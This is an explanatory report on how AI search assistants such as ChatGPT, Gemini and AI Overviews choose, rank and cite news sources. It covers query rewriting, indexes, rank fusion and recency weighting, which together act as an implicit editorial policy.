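# Source Selection in AI Search Assistants as an Implicit Editorial Policy

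## What source selection is and how an assistant arrives at its citations

A search-augmented assistant is a chatbot or answer engine that searches the web, or another store of documents, before it writes an answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Perplexity all do this for at least some questions, as do the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results. An answer draws on a handful of the millions of pages a search system covers, and usually links to some of them. Source selection means all the steps that determine which pages and outlets (news organisations or publications) an assistant retrieves, uses and cites. Researchers usually count outlets by web domain, so everything under reuters.com counts as Reuters.

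The audience for news in this form is small but growing. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, 10% of people surveyed worldwide use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source of news. Those figures cover standalone chatbots, so they exclude people who read AI summaries when they search for news. They also exclude people who look things up with an assistant but don't think of it as news, which is much more common. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in a nine-country survey by the same institute, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information of any kind in the past week, up from 24% in 2025.

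### From a question to an answer with links

Suppose a rail strike begins on Monday, and on Tuesday morning someone asks an assistant why the trains in their region aren't running.

The assistant's language model learned from a very large body of text, and its training ended on some past date. It may have learned a lot about rail unions and pay disputes, but it can't have learned anything about Monday, so the assistant has to decide whether to search. Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, says that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge such as established facts or mathematics. OpenAI also leaves the choice to the model in its main developer interface. A question about the strike would almost certainly trigger a search, but one about how strike ballots work might not.

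Models differ a good deal in how often they skip the search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their developer interfaces. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of them, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned evidence of a search in 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar, which has no option to skip the search, searched every time. When the OpenAI model didn't search, it still wrote a substantive answer, over 1,300 characters on average, with no links. Journalism may well have shaped some of those answers through training, but readers have no way to trace that influence.

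If the assistant does search, it seldom uses the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may draw on the person's approximate location and saved memories. In its example, a question about the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The added year tilts the search towards pages that mention it. Google describes a similar step, called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn might produce one search for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The general term for these techniques is query expansion. In the train example, a query containing "pay dispute" would return rather different articles from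 one containing "passenger disruption", and the user doesn't normally choose the wording.

The queries search an index, which is a stored collection of pages. A page outside the index cannot be selected, however good it is. Google requires that a page be eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet, a short text shown to represent the page, and that the site be included in Google's generative AI features. OpenAI asks site owners to let its crawler, the program that collects pages, access their sites.

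The search tool returns brief results to the model. According to AWS's *Web Search*, Amazon's description of its own tool, each result consists of a title, a web address and a snippet. Anthropic's results also include a field for when the site was last updated. The model therefore receives the outlet's domain, and sometimes the date, along with the text.

The search system ranks the results. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the list before the assistant sees it. Google's AI features rely on its core Search ranking. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to help people find relevant and reliable information. With recent versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can also write and run a small program that filters the results, so that only what it treats as relevant enters the context window, the text a model can work with at one time.

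The assistant may then open a page. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can open a search result and look for particular words in it. If the assistant opens no pages, it bases its account of the strike only on the search results. It can also search again with better queries. Anthropic says one to three searches are typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons.

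Finally, the model writes its answer, combining what it found with what it learned in training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, tested this in GPT-4o, a model several generations old. They supplied search snippets, asked for a ranking of products or firms, then shuffled the snippets and asked again. Rankings of well-known things, such as family SUVs, moved by 2.3 places on average, while rankings of obscure ones, such as family law firms in Toronto, moved by 4.15. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model relies on its training where that training has already given it a settled picture of the subject. A strike that began yesterday is more like the Toronto law firms, because training supplies the background but the week's facts have to come from whichever pages the search returned. Source selection should therefore matter more for news than for most subjects.

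The links come with the answer or just after it, and they're weaker evidence than they look. xAI's *Citations*, another developer guide, states that the model determines when and where to cite, so an answer based on a search may carry no links. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites Google's statement that its models identify further supporting pages while generating a response. Such a link leads to a page that agrees with the sentence, but the sentence may have come from somewhere else.

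### Retrieved, listed and cited sources

Studies of source selection differ in which sources they count. Retrieved sources are the pages that a search returned to the assistant, listed sources are those shown in a panel or list beside the answer, and cited sources are those linked from a statement in the answer.

The companies' labels don't match these terms. In OpenAI's developer interface, "sources" means every address the model consulted, often a longer list than the citations. In ChatGPT, the Sources button opens a panel of cited pages plus "other relevant links". xAI uses "citations" for everything its agent came across, including pages it found irrelevant, and "inline citations" for the links in the text. A researcher who compared xAI's citations with OpenAI's inline links could wrongly conclude that Grok relies on far more outlets, when the two companies just name their data fields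 differently.

In one ChatGPT setting that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded between March and July 2026 for *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ChatGPT retrieved about 23 pages per answer on average and cited six or seven. They got those figures from the stream of data that ChatGPT sends to the browser. More convenient ways of collecting the data show much less. *Measuring AI Search Visibility* examined captures from July 2026 and found that Gemini's developer interface had returned 741 source entries across 179 responses. Every entry was credited in the answer, so the data didn't include the pages Gemini had rejected. For ChatGPT's consumer interface, captured through a commercial scraper, the field of search results held 1,481 addresses and the answers credited 604, but only five of the credited addresses appeared among the search results. That field can't be the pool from which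 ChatGPT picked its sources, so comparing the two lists wouldn't show which pages it passes over.

Many audits, which put set questions to a system or collect its answers, record only the links it cites. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) counted 366,087 cited links in answers collected between March and May 2025 and found that 9% led to news outlets. Such a count shows which outlets were cited. When an outlet is missing, the count can't show whether the search never found the article or the model received it and left it out.

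A study's results also depend on whether it tests the product people use or the bare model behind a developer interface. In *Sources of Truth*, gpt-5.4-mini cited 31 domains in the entire audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The gap was far smaller for the other two companies. In English, Google's model cited 457 domains and AI Overviews cited 468, while Sonar cited 174 and Perplexity cited 221. On this evidence, the developer interface is a tolerable substitute for Google's and Perplexity's products but a poor one for OpenAI's.

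### Ten links and one answer

A page of search results is also a selection, and people rely heavily on whatever is near the top, but readers still choose which results to open. Given ten links about the strike, one person opens the regional newspaper and another the train operator's notice, and each reads an account under its publisher's name, with its own headline and emphasis. When an assistant composes an answer, it chooses among the sources and merges them for the reader. If the union and the operator disagree about what the pay offer was, the answer may give both versions, or one, or a sentence vague enough to cover either. Yang places this in a long line of research on gatekeeping, the process of selecting and highlighting some information while filtering out the rest. Scholars first applied the idea to human editors and journalists and later to algorithms.

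The reader can still follow the links. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents say they always or often click through to the original news source from AI, against 19% from search. The gap partly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% in those markets do, so the 4% amounts to a little under half of actual users, and people tend to overstate habits like this when reporting their own behavior. For the other users, the assistant's choice of outlets is usually final. Among chatbot news users, 33% also ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, so the same system influences both which outlets they see and what they think of them.

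Chen and colleagues compared the domains that four assistants cited with those in Google's top ten results for 1,000 consumer questions of the "best smartphone" type. The overlap, measured as shared domains divided by all the domains in either list, averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, with Gemini and Claude models in between. This measure lowers the scores of short lists, so an assistant that cited five domains, all from a top ten of ten different domains, would score only 50%. The actual averages were still far below that, so the assistants were plainly not summarising Google's first page. The models are old by now and the questions weren't about news, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants or to news questions.

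According to the Reuters Institute, Google disables AI Overviews for certain news queries, particularly those about breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of original reports instead, though questions about the background to the news can still get an overview.

### How settings can amount to an editorial policy

An editorial policy is the set of rules, written or unwritten, that a publisher uses to decide what to publish and whom to rely on. In a newsroom covering the strike, it determines whether the story is worth running, whether the reporter must call both the union and the operator, whether a news agency's copy can run without further checking, and whether an unnamed driver's complaint can be printed. Some of these rules are in a style guide, but many are habits that new reporters learn when an editor sends their copy back.

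An AI search system can favor some publishers over others even if nobody at the company wrote a rule to do so. For example, a system might rank newer pages higher, pass only ten results to the model and be unable to read paywalled articles. Suppose a news agency updates its story on a rail strike every hour, while a regional weekly that has followed the dispute for a year charges for access and comes out on Thursdays. The system leaves the weekly out of Tuesday's answer, and it will do the same at the next strike and in every other town with similar coverage. An editor who told staff to prefer agencies to local weeklies would have produced much the same result, though the engineers may have been thinking only about speed or cost.

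Technical settings can act as an editorial policy in the sense that they have a regular effect on which outlets reach the reader, whatever anyone intended. Whether ranking is an editorial act in any stronger sense is disputed. Regularity alone doesn't prove much, since an assistant might constantly cite one outlet because that outlet did most of the reporting.

Some settings are much closer to newsroom sourcing rules. Google says AI Overviews have "an even higher bar" for showing material from reliable sources on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information is critical. OpenAI lets developers set what is in effect a short sourcing policy, by limiting a search to up to 100 named domains or excluding up to 100.

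Several parts of the search and answer process affect which outlets an assistant cites. Ranking determines which few of the matching pages the model receives. Recency weighting, any rule or tendency that ranks pages higher for being newer, favours outlets that publish quickly and update often. Lists of permitted or forbidden domains and the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) can admit or exclude an outlet by name. The model itself may favour some outlets over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) investigates this by having models play a news editor who must pick one of three articles on the same topic. A licensing agreement, under which an AI company compensates a publisher for the use of its content, may give an assistant access to articles it could not otherwise read.

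## Which pages are retrieved and how they are ranked

Retrieval can exclude an article about the rail strike before the model starts writing its answer. The assistant's search query may not match the article, or the index it searches may not contain it. The article may also match but rank fifteenth when the model receives only the top ten results.

AI companies publish little about how their assistants retrieve and rank pages. The most detailed evidence comes from people in search optimisation, the trade of helping websites rank well, who record the data that ChatGPT sends to their own browsers. They sell advice or software, so they have a reason to make discoveries sound dramatic, and each sees one product through a handful of accounts. But they can see which pages were retrieved and not used, which researchers can't learn by counting links in finished answers.

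The fullest account of this kind is *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), by the search consultancy RESONEO. OpenAI has not confirmed it. In July 2026, RESONEO's staff used a browser extension to capture 1,249 ChatGPT answers, for which ChatGPT had retrieved about 58,000 URLs. They gave the same prompts to free and paid accounts so they could compare ChatGPT's modes.

### The queries an assistant writes

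The number of search queries ChatGPT generates from a question depends on the mode. In RESONEO's data, free answers in instant mode, the fast setting, used a median of one query and retrieved a median of 11 pages. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers and which only paying users had at the time, the medians were six queries and 100 pages. ChatGPT therefore usually ran only one query for a free user's question about the strike, and if an article didn't match that query, no other query could retrieve it.

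According to RESONEO, Dan Petrovic found that Gemini labels each source with the number of the query and the position of the result, so 6.2 means the second result of the sixth query.

The model can also name the sites to search. In *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool*, Suganthan compared captures from one paid account on 16 and 20 August 2026 and found that OpenAI had switched to a new query format. Each search now has its own line, which can include a domain and a number that apparently limits how old the results may be. One line from a football question restricted the search to premierleague.com, and another from a news question listed both theguardian.com and skysports.com.

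When that happens, the model has chosen the outlets before the search begins, so no ranking formula can add a local paper it left out. The choice also depends on the model recalling sites correctly. Suganthan found ChatGPT searching for the prices of a company called Profound at profound.ai, which isn't the company's address. That search returned nothing, but a broader one found the right site.

These targeted searches were common by August, at least in the slower modes. In Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack*, RESONEO co-founder Olivier de Segonzac reports that the site: operator, which limits a search to one website, appeared in 3.5% of queries in free instant mode and 58.1% in paid thinking mode at high effort. The paid figure was 40.8% in late July. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, cites tracking by Promptwatch, a software vendor,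 that dates a similar change to the release of GPT-5.6 in early August.

Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, thinks the purpose of directing searches to familiar sites is to reduce spam. That's plausible, but it also favours outlets already familiar to the model. How much this affects news is unclear, since most published examples direct the model to companies' own websites.

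### Which index the assistant searches

ChatGPT's data stream included a label for the internal system that supplied each result until OpenAI removed it on 21 July 2026. RESONEO found four labels: labrador, bright, oxylabs and serp. It concluded that labrador is OpenAI's own index, and that bright and oxylabs supply results copied by software from Google's results pages.

The evidence for this is decent. RESONEO ran ChatGPT's own queries on Google and Bing and looked for the addresses that bright had supplied. One in three appeared on Google's first page and one in twenty on Bing's. When an address appeared on Google, its title matched Google's character for character nine times in ten, including the dots where Google had cut it short. Labrador's results didn't resemble either engine's. A quarter of its titles were longer than 75 characters, the length at which Bing cuts them off.

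According to Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index*, an article for the software vendor Peec AI, ChatGPT head Nick Turley testified in Google's antitrust case that OpenAI had begun building its own index. Turley said that OpenAI had "significant quality issues" with search data from a partner other than Google, and that Google had declined to work with it. He also said it would take at least five years to find out whether OpenAI's index could ever answer every query. His testimony supports the existence of an in-house index but not RESONEO's account of when ChatGPT uses it.

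According to that account, free instant answers about stable facts drew entirely on labrador. For questions whose answers change within the day, such as who won last night's game, about half the results came from Google. In paid thinking mode, roughly three quarters came from scraped Google results. De Segonzac reasonably infers that the split is due to cost, since OpenAI has to pay for scraped results and already owns its index. If so, the outlets a reader sees depend partly on whether that reader pays for the service.

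In *Grounding at scale*, published in June 2026, Microsoft announced a search system for AI called Web IQ and said that the same infrastructure powers Copilot and ChatGPT. RESONEO never saw a result labelled as Bing's, but others did. Jérôme Salomon of Oncrawl recorded the label on 93.7% of sources in a June capture from a ChatGPT Team account, a workplace plan. In *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, Suganthan describes a web address labelled bing in a colleague's browser and bright in Suganthan's own during the same week. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI uses different suppliers for different accounts. If so, RESONEO's percentages describe its own accounts better than ChatGPT as a whole.

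They are also out of date. In August, RESONEO reran its prompts and found that free users could now choose a mode called Think, which retrieved about as many pages as paid Thinking at medium effort but from a very different source.

| August 2026, same prompts | Free Think | Paid Thinking, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per conversation | 35.3 | 33.9 |
| Domains per conversation | 16.3 | 15.5 |
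| Results from OpenAI's own index | 74.7% | 24.7% |
| Results from scraped Google, web and news | 25.3% | 75.3% |
| Queries using the site: operator | 10.8% | 41.9% |

Paid Thinking retrieved fewer pages than in July, when it retrieved 47.2 per conversation on the same medium-effort prompts, so the July median of 100 pages is probably too high for the current product. Free instant mode retrieved about as many pages as before, but 96.7% of its answers involved some reasoning, up from 0.6% in July.

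In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. That would be hard to explain if ChatGPT simply passed on Google's order. In the same week, Schwartz (2026) described in *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats* tests in which ChatGPT shows plain web results, which would give readers back some of the choice of sources.

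### Finding, merging and reordering the candidates

A search system can't analyze every page in its index closely while a user waits. Microsoft says Web IQ answers 95% of requests in under 165 milliseconds. Retrieval therefore starts with first-stage retrieval, a fast, rough pass that reduces the index to perhaps a few hundred candidates.

Two methods are common at this stage. Keyword search scores a page by how often the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight. Vector search converts the query and every page into long lists of numbers and picks the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Keyword search is good at finding an exact name, such as that of a rail union, while vector search can find an article about a strike that uses only the word "walkout".

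The system may now hold several ranked lists, one for each query or method, and must merge them. The scores on different lists aren't comparable, so a standard technique called reciprocal rank fusion ignores them and uses only positions. For each page, it adds up

score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

over all the lists on which the page appears. Suppose the assistant sends three queries about the strike. A regional weekly with the best report on the pay dispute comes first for one query and doesn't appear for the others, so it scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A news agency comes fifth for all three and scores 3/65, or about 0.046. The agency wins easily, although on no list was it the best match.

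The constant 60 makes first place worth only 15% more than tenth place (1/61 against 1/70), so a page gains far more from appearing on another list than from moving up a list it is already on. If each query returns ten results, a page that appears anywhere on two lists will always beat a page that tops just one. For news, this favours outlets whose stories cover every angle of an event over outlets that know one part of it very well. There is a sensible case for rewarding repeated appearances, because a page that keeps turning up under different wordings is probably relevant.

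Yesilyurt (2025), a practitioner, inferred in *Is RRF the Secret to Dominating AI Citations?* that ChatGPT uses this formula, because its browser code contained settings named "rrf_alpha" and "rrf_input_threshold". The abbreviation fits reciprocal rank fusion, but the code didn't give the constant, and Yesilyurt assumed the usual 60. OpenAI has also rebuilt the search tool since then. When ChatGPT sends only one query, as it usually did in free instant mode, it has no lists from different queries to merge, though it could still use the formula to combine keyword and vector results.

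After merging, a reranker may reorder the candidates. First-stage methods mostly compare a query with information computed in advance about each page. A reranker can examine the query and the page's text together, which is usually more accurate but slower, so it makes sense to run it only on a short list. Rudzki found labels in ChatGPT's shopping experiments in August that seem to describe this arrangement, with keyword search, vector search and a reranker working on a pool of 400 candidates. Shopping runs on a separate product index, so news results may use a different process.

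The reranker is a natural place for a company to build in judgements about quality, because it determines which pages are near the top when the list is cut. It's also the step outsiders know least about. RESONEO could see which pages reached ChatGPT's model and which engine had sent them, but not the scores that ranked them.

### How much of a page the model sees

The model usually receives very little of each page on the list. In RESONEO's captures, an ordinary result from OpenAI's index consisted of an address, a title and about 200 characters of text, or roughly two short sentences. The text came from around the page's main heading and was the same whatever the user had asked. A result from scraped Google had about 160 characters. If the weekly's report opens with a scene on a cold platform and first mentions the pay offer in the fourth paragraph, the snippet won't include the offer.

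Results that OpenAI's index supplied as news came with about 1,100 characters of text. RESONEO couldn't find the wording anywhere on the web and concluded that a machine had summarised each article in advance. Hundreds of outlets without a licensing agreement got the same format, though the permitted length varied for some publishers. These summaries give a news article a better chance of informing an answer than 200 characters would, but they also add a step in which some of the reporting is selected and the rest left out before it reaches the reader. RESONEO reports that ChatGPT cited the underlying article only about one time in eight.

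ChatGPT rarely opened a page to read it in full. It opened 759 pages in the July corpus, a little over 1% of the addresses in its source panels. The opened pages were mainly official documents, regulatory material and other primary sources, and almost all were opened in paid thinking mode. For the median answer, ChatGPT listed about twenty pages at the bottom of the panel, promoted five, cited three in the text and opened none.

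ChatGPT cited 74% of the pages it opened, against 7% of those it only retrieved. De Segonzac emphasizes this gap, but it doesn't show that opening a page causes the citation. The model presumably opens the pages that already look most useful, and it might have cited many of them without opening them.

### Pages fetched in bulk but rarely credited

ChatGPT rarely cites some of the sites it retrieves very often. RESONEO found arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before peer review, in ChatGPT's retrieved results more than 2,600 times. ChatGPT cited arXiv ten times and never opened it. It cited none of the 117 arXiv results that included a snippet, so missing snippets don't explain why it cited the site so rarely. Reddit showed the same pattern.

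Suganthan found an extreme case in August. Asked to recommend live chat software, ChatGPT searched Reddit for opinions on six products it had already named in its query. Of the 221 entries it retrieved in that conversation, 84 were Reddit threads, more than from any other source, but its answer cited only the vendors' own pages.

The traffic can't show whether ChatGPT based its verdict on Reddit threads and then credited the vendors. A recommendation that agrees with Reddit might come from the threads, from vendors' pages that make similar claims, or from what the model learned in training, which probably included plenty of Reddit. RESONEO writes as if Reddit's influence were established, describing ChatGPT as reading preprints and Reddit threads "to form a view". Suganthan also leans that way, but acknowledges that the model may have ignored the threads and that the traffic can't rule this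 out.

To establish influence, a researcher would have to change what the model receives and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o by swapping the names of two products or firms throughout the search snippets and asking for a new ranking. Well-known names moved by 2.60 places on average and obscure ones by 4.63. Shuffling the snippets without changing their content moved the rankings by 2.30 and 4.15 places, so most of the apparent effect of the content could be instability. A convincing test of Reddit's influence would need many runs with the threads and many without them.

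Occasionally a single answer is enough to show which source an assistant relied on. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, made before the fight took place. Google's AI Overview declared Paul the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said that Paul had won. When a distinctive error appears in one source and then in the answer, the connection is fairly clear, but ordinary claims about software or train fares can't be traced this way.

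ChatGPT also cites addresses that don't appear in its search results. In RESONEO's corpus, these made up 85% of citations in instant mode and 31% in thinking mode. Some came from links in maps and product cards. RESONEO suspects that the model wrote others from memory, since many were the homepages of well-known brands. So a list of retrieved pages includes many that may not have affected the answer and omits many that the reader sees cited as sources.

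### Comparisons with ordinary search

Academic researchers can compare the sources in AI search with those on an ordinary results page, although they can't see ChatGPT's internal labels. Their studies cover more systems than the practitioners' do, and most concern Google.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google with five AI systems on 4,706 queries: AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o. The queries came from search logs, chatbot conversations and lists of topics in politics, science and shopping. Sonar drew on an average of 14 pages per query, and AI Overviews and Gemini on nine each. The GPT-4o version that always searched averaged four pages, and the version that could choose whether to search averaged less than one.

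The study compared the domains in Google's AI Overviews with the top 100 search results for the same queries. On average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from the top ten, and 27% were missing even from the top 100, so few people would have scrolled far enough to find those sites.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries over 40 days from 13 March 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. Of the domains those overviews cited, 29.8% appeared nowhere on the first page of results, even though the researchers counted every link on that page, about 32 on average. They infer that AI Overviews select sources by a mechanism distinct from Google's ranking.

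Query expansion could also produce this result without a separate ranking system. Google's model may run several related searches, and a page can rank first for one of them without ranking for the words the user typed. Researchers would need the hidden queries to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the overview links readers to outlets that the ordinary first page would not have shown.

Grossman and colleagues compared exact pages instead of domains. On 7 and 8 December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed the 7,439 for which all three returned sources. Overlap, calculated as in Chen and colleagues' study, averaged 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. At 0.18, two lists of about nine pages share roughly three. Southern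 (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports a study in which Google's results matched ChatGPT's citations more often when whole sites were compared than when exact pages were.

Low overlap with Google's ordinary results is by itself poor evidence that AI search selects sources unusually, because two conventional search engines can overlap even less. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google with Bing on 100 of their queries, using a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list. Google and Bing scored 0.14, while Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini.

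The thousand most popular domains supplied 52.7% of first-ranked sources in ordinary Google results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. AI Overviews cited google.com and youtube.com more often than ordinary search did. Gemini also cited YouTube more often, but by a smaller margin. Some large publishers had blocked the crawler that Google uses for Gemini, which partly explains their absence from Gemini's sources.

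The data don't settle whether a shift towards Google-owned sites is self-dealing, although it has that appearance and regulators may well want to examine it. For example, a broadcaster's news report counts as Google-owned if the link goes to the video on YouTube. The pattern also seems specific to Google's search page. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, analysed the vendor Ahrefs's October 2026 index of AI answers about large American companies. Video and community sites received a median of 21% of citations in AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, and between 0.6% and 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and the Gemini chatbot.

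Claude went further in the same direction as those chatbots. Chen and colleagues classified the sources that several systems cited for 300 questions about consumer electronics. Claude 4.5 Sonnet drew 65% of its citations from independent media and 1% from social platforms, while Google's ordinary results were 41% independent media and 34% social. Perplexity's Sonar Pro drew 50% from independent media and 39% from companies' own sites. A reader who moves from Google to Claude probably gets more journalism and less Reddit, though the models are from 2025 and the questions were about products rather than news.

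AI Overviews give people much more credible sources than they would get by opening links on the first results page at random, but slightly less credible ones than they would get by opening only the top link. Xu and colleagues scored domains from 0 to 1 using expert and public ratings of credibility. Overview sources averaged 0.732 and the whole first page 0.611, partly because overviews link far less often to social media and similar platforms. But people tend to open the top results, and when the researchers compared each overview with only the first link below it, the link scored higher, at 0.777 to 0.740.

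### The same question, different sources

These comparisons all rest on particular runs, and AI systems are less consistent than ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and type of device. The overlap between the two sets of results was 0.78 for ordinary Google search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Results differ more over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the overlap was 45% for ordinary Google search and 18% for AI Overviews.

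For ChatGPT, part of the variation comes from the choice of search engine. For *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts ten times each in July 2026. The main engine changed between runs for 11.6% of the prompts. Two runs shared 27.3% of their combined addresses when the engine stayed the same and 14.9% when it changed. Green collected the data through a commercial scraping service, so logged-in users may see different results.

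Claims about an assistant's editorial policy therefore have to rest on many answers. A newspaper missing from one answer about the strike might appear in another a minute later, but if it is missing from ninety answers in a hundred while a rival appears in eighty, it has found a real tendency.

The variation matters less when different sources lead to the same answer, as they often do. Kirsten and colleagues found that the topics covered in AI answers stayed largely stable over the two months even as the links changed. But on questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, between 9% and 27% of responses switched category within five minutes, depending on the system, even with the randomness setting at zero wherever the researchers could control it. An ordinary results page is more likely to show the disagreement, since all ten of Google's top results fell in the same category for only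 16% of these questions.

Small changes in wording also affect which sources are selected. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, such as by replacing "what is" with "what's" or "United States" with "U.S." On the measure that gives more weight to sources near the top of the list, agreement between AI Overview sources was 0.69 when the same query was repeated and 0.49 when it was edited. For ordinary search, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Gemini's fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, but its agreement was already low for identical queries.

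## How strongly newer pages are favoured

A preference for newer pages can enter a search in four places. The assistant can add a date filter to its query that excludes older pages. The search system can lower a page's ranking score as the page ages. A language model that reranks the results can react to the dates on them. Finally, the stored copy of a page can be weeks older than the live one, so a page that ranks as new reaches the model with old text.

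Assistants seem to cite newer pages than Google returns, at least on shopping questions. Chen and colleagues asked three assistants and Google 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars, then looked for a date on every resulting page. For electronics, the median cited page was 62 days old for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 80 for GPT-4o and 90 for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, while Google's median result was 130 days old. For cars, the assistants' medians ran from 148 to 217 days and Google's was 493. The researchers could date only 44% of Google's car pages, against 61% of Claude's, so the size of the gap is doubtful. Comparing final citations also cannot show where in the process the preference arose.

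### What a half-life does to an old investigation

A simple way to make a score fall with age is

score = relevance × 2^(−age / half-life)

where the half-life is the number of days it takes for a page's score to drop by half. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a regional weekly published an investigation into the rail operator's finances 60 days ago, and that another site published a short rewrite of it yesterday. The search system scores the investigation 0.9 for relevance and the rewrite 0.6.

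| Half-life | Investigation, 60 days old | Rewrite, 1 day old |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.002 | 0.54 |
| 30 days | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 365 days | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The rewrite ranks above the investigation with a 30-day half-life but below it with a one-year half-life. The order switches at a half-life of about 101 days. Because the investigation is 1.5 times as relevant, it ranks higher as long as it is less than log₂(1.5), or 0.585, half-lives older than the rewrite. That is about 18 days with the 30-day half-life and seven months with the one-year half-life.

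An engineer who chooses the half-life therefore also chooses which kinds of outlet to favour. A short half-life helps news agencies, live blogs and sites that rewrite other people's stories, because they always have something new that day. A long one helps big newspapers with deep archives and outlets whose best work takes months, such as investigative non-profits, magazines and small local papers. A long half-life also keeps mistaken stories near the top for longer.

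A date filter is cruder, because a 30-day filter removes the investigation however relevant it is but does not penalise a 29-day-old page.

### The settings observed in ChatGPT

OpenAI's public account of ChatGPT's ranking gives no half-life, so the evidence comes from settings that outsiders have found. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Inside ChatGPT's GPT 5 Search*, reported the line "use_freshness_scoring_profile: true" in the source code of a ChatGPT page, seen in one paid session in August 2025, and took it as a sign that ChatGPT actively prioritises recent content. The name does suggest that recency counts towards a ranking score, but the profile might rank only users' own documents. Some of the neighbouring settings concern files that users connect from services such as Dropbox, and the prompt that Yesilyurt quotes as further evidence is mainly about searching those files. Even if the profile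 does apply to the web, the setting doesn't show how quickly a page's score falls with age.

There is better evidence for the date filters. In the query format that Suganthan captured from one account in August 2026, most searches included a number that varied with the subject. It was 2 for Nvidia's share price, 7 for Premier League results, 30 for software prices, 90 for Nvidia's earnings guidance, 365 for a search of Reddit for opinions on software, and 3,650 for coffee shops in Dubai. Suganthan interprets the number as a window in days, but says this is an assumption.

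The number after the query is probably a recency value. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search* describes an older version of the same format in which that field was labelled "recency". Willison's separate experiments also led him to believe that the tool takes a query, a recency value and a list of domains. It is unclear whether the number is a strict cut-off or only a preference. Suganthan couldn't check, because almost none of the Reddit results carried a date.

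If the number of days is a cut-off, the model makes an editorial decision each time it sets that number, before it has seen any results. A search about the rail strike could return the weekly's investigation if the model allowed 90 days, but not if it treated the strike like football and allowed only seven.

Attempts to get fresh results can also fail when the model adds the wrong year to a query. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a set of tests of OpenAI's developer interface in March 2026, recorded queries with "2023" added, including one for the latest developments in EU AI regulation. Users can't easily correct this, since RESONEO found that writing "today" or "right now" in a question had no measurable effect on ChatGPT's search.

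Once ChatGPT has retrieved a list of pages, their age seems to have very little effect on which ones it cites. Jiang and colleagues compared the publication dates of cited and uncited pages retrieved for the same answer. In a random pair of one cited and one uncited page, the cited page was newer about 48% of the time for GPT-5.3 Instant and 54% for GPT-5.5 Instant. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. This is evidence against the model itself strongly favouring new pages, but a date filter or decay term could still favour them before the list reaches the model.

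### How models react to a date on a passage

Older models did appear to favour newer pages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba as rerankers. They used 129 queries from the TREC Deep Learning collections, in which human judges have graded passages for relevance. For each query, a keyword search supplied 100 passages and the model ranked them. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage, starting with 1 January 1926 for the top-ranked passage and moving forward a year at a time to 2025 for the hundredth. They left the text itself unchanged and had the model rank the list again.

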